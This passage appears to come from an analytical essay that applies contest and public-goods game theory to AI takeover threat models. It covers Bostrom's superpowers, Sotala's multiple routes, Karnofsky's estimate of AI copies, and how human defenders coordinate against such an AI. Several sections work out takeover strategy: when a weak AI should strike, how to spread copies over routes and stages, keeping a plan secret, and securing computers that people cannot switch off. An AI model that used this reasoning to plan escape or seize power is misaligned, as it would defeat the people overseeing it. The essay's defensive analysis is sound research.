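Wang and colleagues' adversary trained under conditions that people facing a hostile AI system could not count on. KataGo stayed the same, the adversary could play against a copy as often as it liked, and losing a game wasted only computing time. An AI system trying to take power could change its plans once it noticed what its opponents were doing, or avoid situations it handles badly. People might get only one attempt to stop it. The system's developers could test copies beforehand, perhaps with better access than Wang and colleagues had, but these tests would help only if the copies behaved as the system would in a real conflict.

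An attacker's success seems to depend less on having a copy of the exact opponent than on the opponent's inability to learn. Pelrine learned the attack from game records and used it against a bot that the team did not run. Other players beat FineArt, a program whose code is not public. But none of these programs could learn from a defeat and avoid the same trap in the next game. KataGo improved between versions with its developer's help, but new attacks still beat it, which is some evidence that slow repairs are not enough. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates while an opponent is still searching for a weakness, but did not test one.

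The same limits apply to an AI system looking for weak points in human defences. It could not practise against an unchanging copy of a government or company, and people change their behaviour after an attack. Strong human Pokémon players who lost to the program at first could work out how to beat it after enough games.

Unlike the students in the laboratory, such a system would also have far more than a cent at stake, so it would have good reason to work out whether one concentrated attack or several smaller ones would serve it better. The students' preference for attacking a single target is therefore a poor guide to what it would do.

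## Does taking power require an AI to be strong at one thing, at everything, or in total?

Beating KataGo took one narrow skill. Taking control of a society would presumably take more, but people disagree about how much. Some expect a single overwhelming ability to be enough. Others think an AI would have to be good at nearly everything, and still others think human-level ability would be enough if there were enough copies. These views correspond, respectively, to applying the best-shot, weakest-link and summation rules to an AI's capability profile, which lists how strong it is in each domain.

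### One strength that buys the others

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group.

| Superpower | Use in taking power |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
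| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force or surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the attempt |

Bostrom argues that an AI with the first superpower, intelligence amplification, could use it to acquire the other five. An AI that excels at strategy might acquire the others more slowly, by steering its developers into making it more intelligent. On this view, an AI's strongest ability matters most because it determines how strong its other abilities will become.

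The answer depends heavily on how a superpower is defined. An AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so being the best at something is not enough. An AI that produced more than every other firm and country put together could buy a great deal. Bostrom also doubts that an AI could have one superpower for long without the others. An engineering AI, for example, might need broad abilities to understand what people wanted and deal with unexpected faults. If so, a single superpower would mainly be a sign that the AI was strong in general.

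An AI also needs time to develop the strengths it lacks. Bostrom thinks that a patient, unified civilization with no opponents could start from quite modest abilities and develop the rest, and that humanity's abilities are already enough. An AI with opponents can't count on having that time. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagines an AI that can only trade shares but gathers trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on building more general AI. That would work only while people were willing to accept the money, and another reader replies that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader own so much.

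The same post quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom points out that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. A superintelligent AI's relation to us might be like a human's to a mouse, or like an elephant's to a mouse.

### Several routes to the same end

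In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) drops the assumption that an AI must become superintelligent, meaning far better than people in almost every domain, before it can take power. A superintelligence is worrying because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

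This also answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no system could be superhuman in all of them. The AI would need to be superhuman only in the ones that matter, and how good it had to be would depend on the defences it met. Sometimes the level required is low. Sotala points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

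*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that Sotala's post summarizes, describes many scenarios, any one of which could lead to disaster. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they can overlap, since an AI that had slowly gained power might later find a way to become much stronger. The overall danger may be considerable even if each scenario is unlikely. For example, if four independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds.

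Sotala's crucial capabilities are more useful for judging whether an AI could cause destruction than whether it could take control. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which allows complete world domination, from a major one, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. One capability could plausibly cause such a catastrophe, but to rule afterwards, an AI would also have to keep power stations running, put down resistance and replace the work of people who refused to cooperate. A catastrophe could still make a later power grab easier, because institutions in turmoil find it harder to coordinate and plan.

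### Close to the best at everything

Sceptics about AI takeover argue that an AI would have to plan, persuade people, break into computers, control machinery, do research, build what it designed and run large organizations. At each of these tasks, it would face opponents who specialize in it. In the strictest version of the argument, the AI must be close to the best in the world at all seven.

Suppose "close to the best" means in the top 0.1%. The chance of being in the top 0.1% in all seven abilities would be one in 10²¹ if the abilities were statistically independent, and one in a thousand if they always went together. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the abilities are linked.

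In people, different abilities are only loosely linked, partly because nobody has time to master seven professions. AI models have tended to improve at many things at once. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, while an adult usually gets better at one or two things in a year. Large gaps between a model's abilities can still remain.

Sceptics reply that the AI's opponents improve too, and that a generalist will lose to a team of specialists. The best triathlete would lose a relay against the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) makes a related case for specialized AI systems. It argues that the usual objections to specialization make sense for human workers and, for that reason, support specialization in machines. One such objection is that a lifetime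 of one repetitive task may be bad for a person, which hardly applies to a program.

Specialized programs protect people only if the AI cannot use them too. A language model that plays chess badly can run a chess program. If the strongest systems are teams of specialized programs managed by a general-purpose AI, the outcome may depend on who controls the team. If people could still replace the managing AI after it rebelled, they would lose little by doing so, but if it had locked them out, it could use every specialized program.

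Another sceptical argument is that training removes the flaws that hurt an AI at the tasks it practises but may leave others, and nobody trains an AI to conquer the world. The reply is that companies do want AIs to plan, persuade, find security holes, do research and manage large organizations, so ordinary commercial work would provide much of the necessary practice. That work would not cover every step. Calculation alone often cannot predict how a new material or machine will behave, so the AI would have to experiment, which takes time and might expose it.

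Requiring an AI to be strong at everything is probably too strict. It doesn't need to be among the best at persuasion if its route to power involves no persuasion. But the sceptics are right that any one route is likely to require several abilities, and that strength in one won't make up for failure in another.

### Waiting until the gaps close

Sotala explains why an AI that knew its own weaknesses might try to take power before overcoming them. If two AIs could each take power after enough preparation, each risks the other moving first, so each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

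Suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking power would rise from 10% today to 90% in three years as it overcame its weaknesses. Each year there is some risk that a rival acts first or that people discover the plan, and either would make it fail. The table shows the AI's overall chance of success, estimated from today, for each date it might act.

| When it acts | Chance if it can still act | Overall, 20% yearly risk | Overall, 60% yearly risk | Overall, 70% yearly risk |
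|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one year | 30% | 24% | 12% | 9% |
| After two years | 60% | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| After three years | 90% | 46% | 6% | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 20%, the AI does best to wait the full three years. At 60% it should act after one year, and at 70% it should act immediately, with nearly all its weaknesses still in place. Rivals and good detection therefore make those weaknesses matter more and early, failed attempts more likely. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many AIs turn on humanity while still weak, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

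A failed attempt would warn people, who could tighten security and regulate or ban similar systems. If defences then improved faster than AIs did, later systems might never be able to take power. But if an AI makes an attempt with a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger AIs soon, it may well be right about them. Its failure is then good news only if those stronger AIs are safe or people act quickly on the warning.

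### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky makes the case for summation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Using estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year.

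This many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The figure is a rough bound and depends heavily on the computing power needed to run each copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of the report's central estimate. At the central estimate, the same computers would run only about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using the central estimates for everything would make his argument stronger, though for a later date. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and research how to run themselves more efficiently, so their number could grow. He compares the danger to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

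Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate against humans. If they do, he argues, it doesn't matter that many companies and governments have their own AIs, because the outcome depends on the total number and resources on each side. The sceptics' team of specialists might then all side against humans.

The efforts of many AI copies add up only when the work can be divided among them. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for security flaws, but a thousand people who cannot read Chinese are no better than one at translating a Chinese letter. The result of such a task depends only on the best copy, so adding identical copies does not improve it.

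Identical copies also fail in the same way. If each copy has a 10% chance of success and the copies fail independently, at least one of 100 will almost certainly succeed, but if they all fail for the same reason, 100 copies have the same 10% chance as one. The ring attack on KataGo exploited a flaw that every copy of the program would have shared, so running more copies would not have helped. An AI could reduce this problem by training its copies differently, but they may then disagree about the plan.

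Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. Suppose each of 300 million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the plan. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one copy exposes it is 26%. If each copy's chance is one in 100 million, the total rises to 95%. For secrecy, then, a population of AIs follows the weakest-link rule. Identical copies help, because if one would keep the secret, the others probably would too.

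People could also shut down the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find some way to secure computers that people could not switch off. The rest of his argument depends on the AIs succeeding at this separate task, because their numbers and earnings could decide the outcome only if they did.

### How far one ability can replace another

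The three views differ on how easily strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under the weakest-link rule and infinite under summation. They call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

Suppose output is an equally weighted power mean of ten tasks, and an AI becomes a hundred times better at one of them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises by only 11%. If the elasticity is two, output rises to 3.6 times its old level, and if the tasks are perfect substitutes, it rises to 10.9 times.

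The kind of conversion Bostrom describes raises the elasticity over time. A fortune is a poor substitute for an army on the day of a confrontation, but its owner might use it to raise one over ten years. Opponents who shorten the time available therefore push the AI from something like summation towards the weakest-link rule, even if its abilities stay the same.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks also affects which tasks are most worth investing in. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model of how AI spreads across tasks, capital tends to go to the tasks with the least data when tasks are complements, but can keep going to tasks that are already productive when they are substitutes. An AI preparing to take power would face the same choice between improving its weakest abilities and building on its strongest.

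Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is a well-known model of complements. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the name to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which involved a defective O-ring gasket. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of each task by the quality of the others, as reliabilities multiply in a series system. A product made in ten steps, each done at 99% quality, keeps about 90% of its value. If one step falls to 50%, the product keeps only about 46%, and doing the other nine perfectly would raise that only to 50%.

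The economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning to AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he finds that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks, limiting how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. Jones and Christopher Tonetti find a similar limit in a model where AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas but the elasticity among tasks is below one. In the ten-task example with an elasticity of one half, even unlimited ability at nine tasks raises output only tenfold, because the tenth still limits output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

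*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of work done on the task, or the value of one more unit of that work, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. People may keep such work when computing power is limited because automating it costs too much, but if computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price. An AI without robots would likewise depend on people for physical work, but only while robots remained too expensive or too clumsy.

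*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which builds on Kremer's theory, finds that the gains from automation depend on both how many tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in a workflow. In a secret plan, the arrangement would also affect the risk of discovery. An AI that needed people only for the last two of eight steps would have to bring them in once, while one that needed them at every second step would have to bring them in four times, and each time somebody might discover the plan.

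### Why conflict differs from production

These models apply only partly to conflict. In Jones's work, a bottleneck limits how much an economy can produce, but in a conflict an AI only has to be stronger than its opponents. A tenfold gain is far less than unlimited growth, but it would still be an enormous advantage in a war.

A firm can also pay others to do what it does badly. People would mostly refuse to help an AI if they knew it meant to overthrow them, though it might hire people who did not know. Humans resisting a power grab would also aim at the AI's weakest point if they could find it, whereas a factory has no opponent trying to make its worst task worse. In both respects, gaps in ability do more harm in conflict than in production.

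An AI that is bad at persuasion can look for a route to power that doesn't need it, whereas a car maker has to solve the problem of brakes because a car without them is useless. Bottlenecks in the economy therefore show where an AI might struggle, but they do not prove that every route to power involves them.

### The best route, its worst stage and the total at each stage

All three rules can apply to the same attempt. Like the attacker of the walled city, an AI can take its best route, but that route is only as strong as its weakest stage. Summation applies within each stage, where copies and other resources add up as far as the work can be divided. In short:

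strength = the maximum over routes of the minimum over stages of (copies at that stage × skill per copy)

Suppose an AI has 100 copies and must work on both stages of a route at the same time. On the first route, each copy contributes 5 units of strength at one stage and 1 at the other. The AI's best split is about 17 copies on the easy stage and 83 on the hard one, which gives a strength of about 83 at both. On the second route, each copy contributes 2 units at either stage, so an even split gives a strength of 100 at both. The second route is better, even though the AI's greatest skill is useful only on the first.

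The weakest-link rule applies less strictly when an AI can move copies to its weak stage. On the first route, doubling the skill of 5 raises strength by 9%, doubling the skill of 1 raises it by 71%, and doubling the number of copies doubles it. An elasticity of substitution of one half gives the same pattern. If the stages come one after another, all 100 copies can work on each in turn, and the worst stage alone sets the limit. In either case, a skill of zero at any stage gives the whole route zero strength, however many copies there are.

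Paarporn and Marden describe a contest with this structure, called network path defence. The defender's objective, which they call "Best-shot of Weakest-link", is to hold every point on at least one path from a source to a destination, for example to keep a message or a convoy moving. The attacker's objective, "Weakest-link of Best-shot", is to block every path by taking at least one point on each. In a power grab, the AI is in the defender's position, because it needs one complete route, and the humans are in the attacker's.

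The reasoning behind the General Lotto results for n targets also solves a simple version of this game, in which the routes share no stages. Say there are k routes with s stages each, the AI has an average budget of X and the humans have Y, and the higher effort wins each stage. The AI picks a route at random and puts the same amount on all its stages. The humans pick one stage at random on each route and put the same amount on all of those. One unit of strength then costs the AI s units and the humans k, so the game reduces to a single contest between budgets of X/s and Y/k. The AI succeeds with probability

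kX/(2sY) if kX is below sY, and

1 − sY/(2kX) otherwise.

Neither side can do better. If the AI spreads its resources over several routes, on average only 1/s of those resources will be at the stages the humans have picked. If the humans concentrate on fewer routes, they are more likely to miss the one the AI is using.

With three routes of four stages each and equal budgets, the AI succeeds 37.5% of the time. To reach 50%, it needs a budget a third larger than the humans'. With twelve such routes, it would reach 50% with only a third of the humans' budget. Doubling the number of routes helps the AI as much as doubling its budget, and doubling the number of stages hurts it as much as halving its budget. This supports both Sotala's emphasis on many routes and the sceptics' emphasis on many stages.

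### Finding and blocking the routes

The budget model assumes that the humans know every route. A second example, with fixed probabilities, shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose again that there are three routes of four stages, and that each stage independently has an 80% chance of success. The 80% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. Any one route then succeeds 41% of the time, and at least one of the three succeeds 79% of the time. Each cut in the table lowers the chance of success at one stage from 80% to 20%.

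| What the opponents do | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% |
| Cut one stage on every route | 28% |
| Cut one stage on two routes and miss the third | 52% |
| Make all three cuts on the same route | 65% |

Three cuts lower the AI's chance by 51 percentage points when the opponents spread them out, but by only 14 points when they concentrate them on one route. The third row matters most in practice. An opponent who finds only two of the three routes leaves the AI with better than even odds, and Sotala warns that there may be dangerous combinations of abilities that nobody has thought of yet. The AI, likewise, may not know which stages its opponents have strengthened.

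The most doubtful assumption in the example is that stages succeed or fail independently. Shared causes can help an AI with one long route and hurt one that relies on having several. Suppose everything depends on how alert people are. Half the time they are alert, and each stage has a 60% chance of success. The rest of the time they are not, and every stage succeeds. The average for each stage is still 80%, but the chance that a particular route succeeds rises from 41% to 56%, because its stages now tend to succeed together. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds falls from 79% to 67%, because the routes now tend to fail together, which makes them worse backups for each other.

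Routes can also share a stage. If all three routes start with the same stage, and the AI still has an 80% chance of passing it, the AI's overall chance of success is 71%. Cutting the chance of passing that stage to 20% lowers the overall chance to 18%, which is better for the opponents than making a separate cut on each route. They also don't need to know how the routes continue after that stage.

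Securing computers that people cannot switch off may be such a stage, since it is hard to see how an AI could hold power without them. But there may be several ways to complete it. Sotala lists reasons people might free an AI themselves, including commercial pressure, criminal aims, ethical conviction, misplaced confidence in its safety and personal desperation. An AI could also be in charge while still officially confined, if a company relied on its advice so heavily that nobody dared to go against it.

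A shared stage with several ways through it is harder to block. If there are five independent ways, each with a 27.5% chance of working, the AI gets through the stage 80% of the time. To bring that down to 20%, people would have to cut the chance of each to about 4%. If they eliminated four of the five and overlooked the last, the AI would still get through the stage 27.5% of the time, and its overall chance would be about 24%.

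## Are human defenders only as strong as their least careful member?

In the examples of routes and stages, people acted as a single opponent that could decide where to cut. In practice, AI developers, cloud providers, power companies and governments each decide how much to spend on security, and some care much more than others. The attackers might also be several AI systems with different goals.

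*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a conflict of this kind. The attackers' efforts combine by the best-shot rule and the defenders' by the weakest-link rule, and the ratio form gives each side's chance of winning. Everyone chooses an effort at the same time, and each unit of effort lowers that person's payoff by 1. Every member of the winning side enjoys the prize.

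As in the public goods games, only one attacker is active in any equilibrium, and all the defenders make the same effort. If winning is worth A to the active attacker and D to the least motivated defender, then at the defenders' highest equilibrium

effort of each defender = A × D²/(A + D)²

effort of the attacker = A² × D/(A + D)²

chance that the defence holds = D/(A + D)

Suppose that holding out is worth 100 to each of two defenders and 40 to a third, and that winning is worth 20 to the attacker. Each defender spends 8.9, the attacker spends 4.4, and the defence holds 67% of the time. If holding out were also worth 100 to the third defender, each defender would spend 13.9 and the defence would hold 83% of the time. The first two defenders' payoffs would rise from 58 to 69 each, even after the extra spending.

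The number of defenders does not appear in these formulas, so ten defenders hold as often as two if the least motivated member of each group is equally motivated. A larger group is more likely to include somebody careless, but its size does not directly matter because the model has a single contest. The lone defender with many fronts, by contrast, could be unlucky at any of them. If each of the three defenders faced a separate contest with the same efforts, all three would hold only 30% of the time.

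The defenders can also get stuck at a lower level of effort, as in the coordination games. Even if all three value holding out at 100, they may each put in only 1 unit because they expect the others to put in no more, and the defence then holds only 22% of the time. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, studies contests in which every group follows the weakest-link rule. There too, the members who value the prize least decide the outcome, nobody free rides, and there are many equilibria. Only one of these equilibria gives no group's members a reason to change their efforts together.

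A binding agreement can do better than any of these equilibria. If the defenders who value holding out at 100, 100 and 40 chose the common effort that maximized their combined payoff, each would spend 12.8 and the defence would hold 80% of the time. All three would be better off, but the defender with the value of 40 would then want to cut back to about 8. Somebody would therefore have to enforce the agreement, which a legal minimum standard for security could do.

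Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *Best-shot versus weakest-link in political lobbying*, also analyse the version in which the higher effort always wins, so members randomize. In one type of equilibrium, each member of the weakest-link group has a positive chance of making the lowest effort in the range. If each of five defenders independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 41%.

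### Why the most motivated member may stay idle

A second attacker who values winning at 30 may still do nothing if she joins one who values it at 20. While the first attacker spends 4.4, their side wins a third of the time, so she gets an average payoff of 10 without spending anything. If she also spent, her best choice would be 7.4, which would raise their chance to 46% but lower her payoff to 6.2. Under summation, she could add just 3 units to the first attacker's 4.4 and get 10.7.

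There is also an equilibrium in which she acts and the first attacker stays idle. The defence then holds 57% of the time instead of 67%.

Chowdhury and colleagues find that the same thing can happen when every group follows the best-shot rule. The most motivated member can stay idle if she values the prize at no more than (1 + √p)² times what the active member does, where p is the group's chance of winning while she does nothing. The limit is 1.7 when p is 10%, 2.9 when it is 50%, and 3.8 when it is 90%. The most motivated member is therefore more likely to be able to stay idle when her group is already likely to win without her.

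In the example with two attackers, p is one third and the limit is about 2.5, so even an attacker who valued winning at 49 could leave the work to the one who valued it at 20. Chowdhury and Topolyan give a stricter condition that caps the first attacker's value at 40, apparently because they let the defenders adjust to the new attacker, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require.

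These equilibria give a strong country or company a reason to join a coalition. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the strongest member would gain little from having partners if it always did the work. But the result can be worse for the group. If a large AI laboratory leaves the search for a dangerous flaw to a smaller one, the search will probably be less thorough.

People cannot count on hostile AI systems to free ride on each other in this way, because copies that shared a single goal would have no reason to. If the two attackers in the example acted as one, winning would be worth 50 to them together, and the defence would hold only 44% of the time.

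### What groups did in the laboratory

In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) tested all three rules on 108 undergraduates at Purdue University, 36 for each rule. In each of 30 rounds, two groups of three competed in a ratio-form contest. Each group had one strong player, who received 60 tokens if the group won, and two weak players, who received 30 each. Every player started each round with 60 tokens, worth $1.20, and chose how many to spend on the group. The computer randomly reassigned groups and roles after each round.

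The table gives the predicted figure and then the observed average. Group effort is the total, the maximum or the minimum, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Strong player | Each weak player | Group effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 / 18.9 | 0 / 10.8 | 15 / 40.5 |
| Best-shot | 15 / 15.2 | 0 / 4.7 | 15 / 19.9 |
| Weakest-link | 7.5 / 7.7 | 7.5 / 7.0 | 7.5 / 4.8 |

Under summation the weak players should have left all the spending to the strong one, but they contributed in about 70% of cases. Most of the students were risk-averse, which should have made them spend less, so fear of risk cannot explain this. Sheremeta thinks they most likely contributed because they identified with their group, but also mentions the pleasure of winning and the fact that they were given their tokens for free. Companies that share responsibility for security might show some of the same loyalty, but they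 would be spending their own money.

Under the best-shot rule, the weak players contributed only 28% of the time. The strong player usually made the largest effort but contributed nothing 26% of the time. Sheremeta suggests that the difference in prizes helped players agree on who should act.

Under the weakest-link rule, average contributions were close to the theory's prediction, but members of the same group contributed different amounts. About a third of what players spent was above their group's minimum and so achieved nothing. These groups still did much better than the large groups of van Huyck and colleagues, whose efforts collapsed. Sheremeta credits competition between groups, but the groups' small size may be just as important, because pairs also coordinated well in the earlier experiment.

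The same students also played 30 rounds in which one group's prizes were 90, 15 and 15, while the other group kept 60, 30 and 30. The first group therefore had a more motivated leader but less motivated followers than the second.

| Rule | Predicted chance that the group with the 90 wins | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 60% | 41% |
| Best-shot | 60% | 56% |
| Weakest-link | 33% | 42% |

A strong leader helped only under the best-shot rule. Under summation, the theory predicted that the strong leader would win, but the weak players in the other group contributed 12 tokens each, while the leader's partners contributed 7.2.

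Both groups in a contest always followed the same rule, so the experiment did not set weakest-link defenders against best-shot attackers. If we pit the observed weakest-link group effort of 4.8 against the best-shot effort of 19.9, the defenders win 19% of the time, while the theory predicts 33% for players with these prizes. This comparison is only rough, because people might spend differently against a different kind of opponent.

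### Protection, insurance and the weakest target

Members of a computer network can protect themselves, which makes a successful attack less likely, or insure themselves, for example with backups, which makes the loss smaller. In 2008, Jens Grossklags, Nicolas Christin and John Chuang combined this choice with different aggregation rules. Heimann and Nochenson (2012) list the five resulting games in *Identifying Tipping Points in a Decision-Theoretic Model of Network Security*. One uses the weakest-link rule, another uses the best-shot rule, and a third uses a form of summation based on the average level of protection.

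In the other two games, the attacker hits only the least protected member, called the "weakest target". One member's carelessness therefore makes the others safer, whereas under the weakest-link rule it would endanger everyone. The two games differ in whether the target's own protection can still stop the attack.

The two rules also create different incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who expects someone else to let the attacker in should buy insurance instead of protection, which lowers the group's minimum further. Under the weakest-target rule, members try to outspend each other. Suppose three firms each lose 30 if the attacker hits them, protection costs 1 per unit, and the attacker picks at random if they are equally protected. With equal protection, each firm loses 10 on average, and any of them can escape by spending slightly more than the other two. Spending rises until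 one firm would rather take the loss than keep up. The others can then cut their protection to almost nothing, and spending starts to rise again, so no fixed set of efforts is an equilibrium.

Insurance lowers the maximum that firms will spend in this race. If backups that cost 12 reduce the loss from 30 to 5, no firm will pay more than 17 for protection, because the backups and the remaining loss together cost 17.

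Whether a hostile AI would create a weakest-link or a weakest-target problem depends on what it could do with its first victim. If it only stole money from a careless company, that company's presence would make the others safer. If it used the company's computers to run more copies of itself and attack everyone else, the company's carelessness would endanger them all. Insurance helps less against a power grab. A hospital can keep paper records and a utility can keep manual controls, but nobody could collect compensation for a permanent loss of control.

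Putting one person in charge of a network removes the free riding but does not guarantee protection. In Heimann and Nochenson's model, an administrator chooses between protecting every machine and protecting none. Suppose an unprotected machine has a 50% chance of catching a virus from outside, each unprotected machine has a 10% chance of infecting any other, and protection costs 80% of what a machine is worth on average. With five machines the administrator should protect none, and with nine or more she should protect them all, because infections inside the network become more likely as it grows. A government deciding for a whole industry would face the same choice, though a possible loss of control would make the stakes much higher.

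### Which tasks depend on the least careful member

Defending against a power grab involves several tasks, and the defenders' efforts combine differently in each.

| Task | Rule among the defenders | Who limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping every dangerous AI system contained | Weakest-link | The least careful holder |
| Finding a flaw and publishing the fix | Best-shot | The best team that chooses to look |
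| Installing the fix | Weakest-link if a breach spreads, otherwise summation | The slowest to install it, or everyone |
| Watching for incidents | Close to summation | Everyone, if they watch different things |

Containment is the hardest of these for a careful developer to influence, because its restraint helps only until a less careful developer catches up. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can plan serious cyberattacks and decides not to release it. Two other developers will reach the same level, one after three months and the other after eight. If only the slower one would publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the first developer's restraint delays public access to this capability by eight months. If the faster one would publish, the delay is three months, whatever the slower one does.

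Those months help only if people use them to strengthen their defences. If power companies and hospitals need a year to fix the flaws that such a model could find, an eight-month delay leaves them exposed for four months. The lag in the dangerous skill matters more than the lag on general tests, because an open model could be far behind on average but close behind at finding security flaws. Anyone who steals the careful developer's weights can remove the delay altogether.

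The search for flaws is more forgiving because one success is enough for everyone, but the most capable defenders may leave the work to others. One remedy is to offer large rewards for the best discovery. *Optimal Group Contest* (Lee and Song, 2014) finds that an organizer who gives more weight to the strongest members' performance gets even more effort from them, while the weaker members free ride. But such rewards would not improve the least careful company's security.

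Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw is, so people who are slow to install it can be in more danger than before. Finding the flaw is a best-shot task, but it creates a weakest-link task, installing the fix on every machine, wherever one unrepaired machine gives access to the rest.

Monitoring comes closer to summation because each organization sees only part of what an AI is doing. If an AI lightly probes the security of ten companies and each has a 5% chance of noticing, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If every company doubled its chance to 10%, the chance that at least one notices would rise to 65%. These figures hold only if the companies' chances are independent, which they would not be if all ten relied on the same monitoring software. A company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment alone but shares the benefit with everyone, so companies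 will probably report too little.

### What defensive AI could change

Supporters of defensive AI hope that AI systems that reliably follow their owners' intentions could protect people from AI systems that don't. Such systems could look for software flaws, detect new pathogens, watch other AI systems and help officials decide what to do in an emergency. This argument is strongest for finding flaws and monitoring, where one defender's work can benefit the rest.

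Under the weakest-link rule, much depends on who adopts the technology. In the first example, holding out is worth 100, 100 and 40 to the three defenders, and winning is worth 20 to the attacker. Now suppose an AI assistant triples the effect of each unit of effort.

| Who uses the assistant | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% |
| The two most motivated defenders | 67% |
| All three defenders | 86% |
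| All three defenders and the attacker | 67% |

In the second row, the two motivated defenders spend less to match the third one's effort, but nobody is any safer. If the defenders' efforts added up instead, one motivated defender with the assistant would be enough to raise the chance to 94%. The last row shows that better technology for everyone need not change the balance.

Critics also point out that a defensive AI must obey the law, because its owner would be liable for what it did. A hostile AI could break into servers, spend stolen money and trick people into helping it. A defensive AI would usually need a careless company's permission, or police powers, even to remove an intruder from that company's network. But defenders can openly use money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. A government could also give a defensive AI wider powers, though these would let it do more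 damage if it turned out to be untrustworthy.

Supporters often recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer stops what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, an attack that must pass all three succeeds only 0.8% of the time. But if each layer guards a different route to a takeover, such as cyberattack, biological attack or manipulation, an AI that tried all three routes would get through at least one 49% of the time. A defensive AI that was excellent in two of these areas would still leave the third open.

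### When a strong defender can cover for a weak one

The simplest way for a strong defender to make up for a weak one is to pay for its security. In public goods problems, gifts to the weakest member can leave the giver better off. Lee finds the same in contests, where members who value the prize highly have an incentive to subsidize those who value it less.

In the first example, the two motivated defenders could pay 60% of the third one's costs. The third would then match an effort of 13.9, and the defence would hold 83% of the time instead of 67%. If the two split the subsidy equally, each would have a payoff of 65 instead of 58, and if one paid all of it, that defender would still get 61. But a single strong defender could not afford to support many weak ones. If two members valued holding out at 40, no subsidy would be worth its cost to a defender paying alone.

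The attacker's response also affects how much a subsidy achieves. The attacker tries hardest when the two sides are evenly matched. Raising the weakest defender's motivation from 40 to 100 cuts the attacker's effort from 4.4 to 2.8. Raising it from 5 to 20 increases the attacker's effort from 3.2 to 5, but the defence still holds 50% of the time instead of 20%.

A subsidy works only if the strong defender knows who is weak and the weak one will accept help. Some companies hide their weaknesses from competitors, and a government may not let a foreign rival inspect its AI laboratories. A developer that wants to publish a powerful model may already have enough money for security.

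If a weak member refuses help, the others can try to cut themselves off from it, like the islander who builds a dike along the inland border. A power company can keep its control systems off the internet so that a rogue AI on someone else's servers cannot reach them. This protects the company's own equipment, but not the suppliers and customers it depends on.

Strong defenders can also act after a failure. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of letting its AI escape, and a government team can shut down three quarters of escaped systems before they do serious harm. The chance of serious harm is then 5%, and a team that stopped 90% of escaped systems would lower it to 2%. The team has to find the AI in time and have the authority to switch off the computers it is using, some of which may be abroad. The team may also fail if several systems escape at once.

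Published weights are much harder to deal with in this way. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, other developers and governments, however strong, can't be sure of deleting every copy. They can still protect what the model might attack and limit access to the large numbers of computers needed to run many copies.

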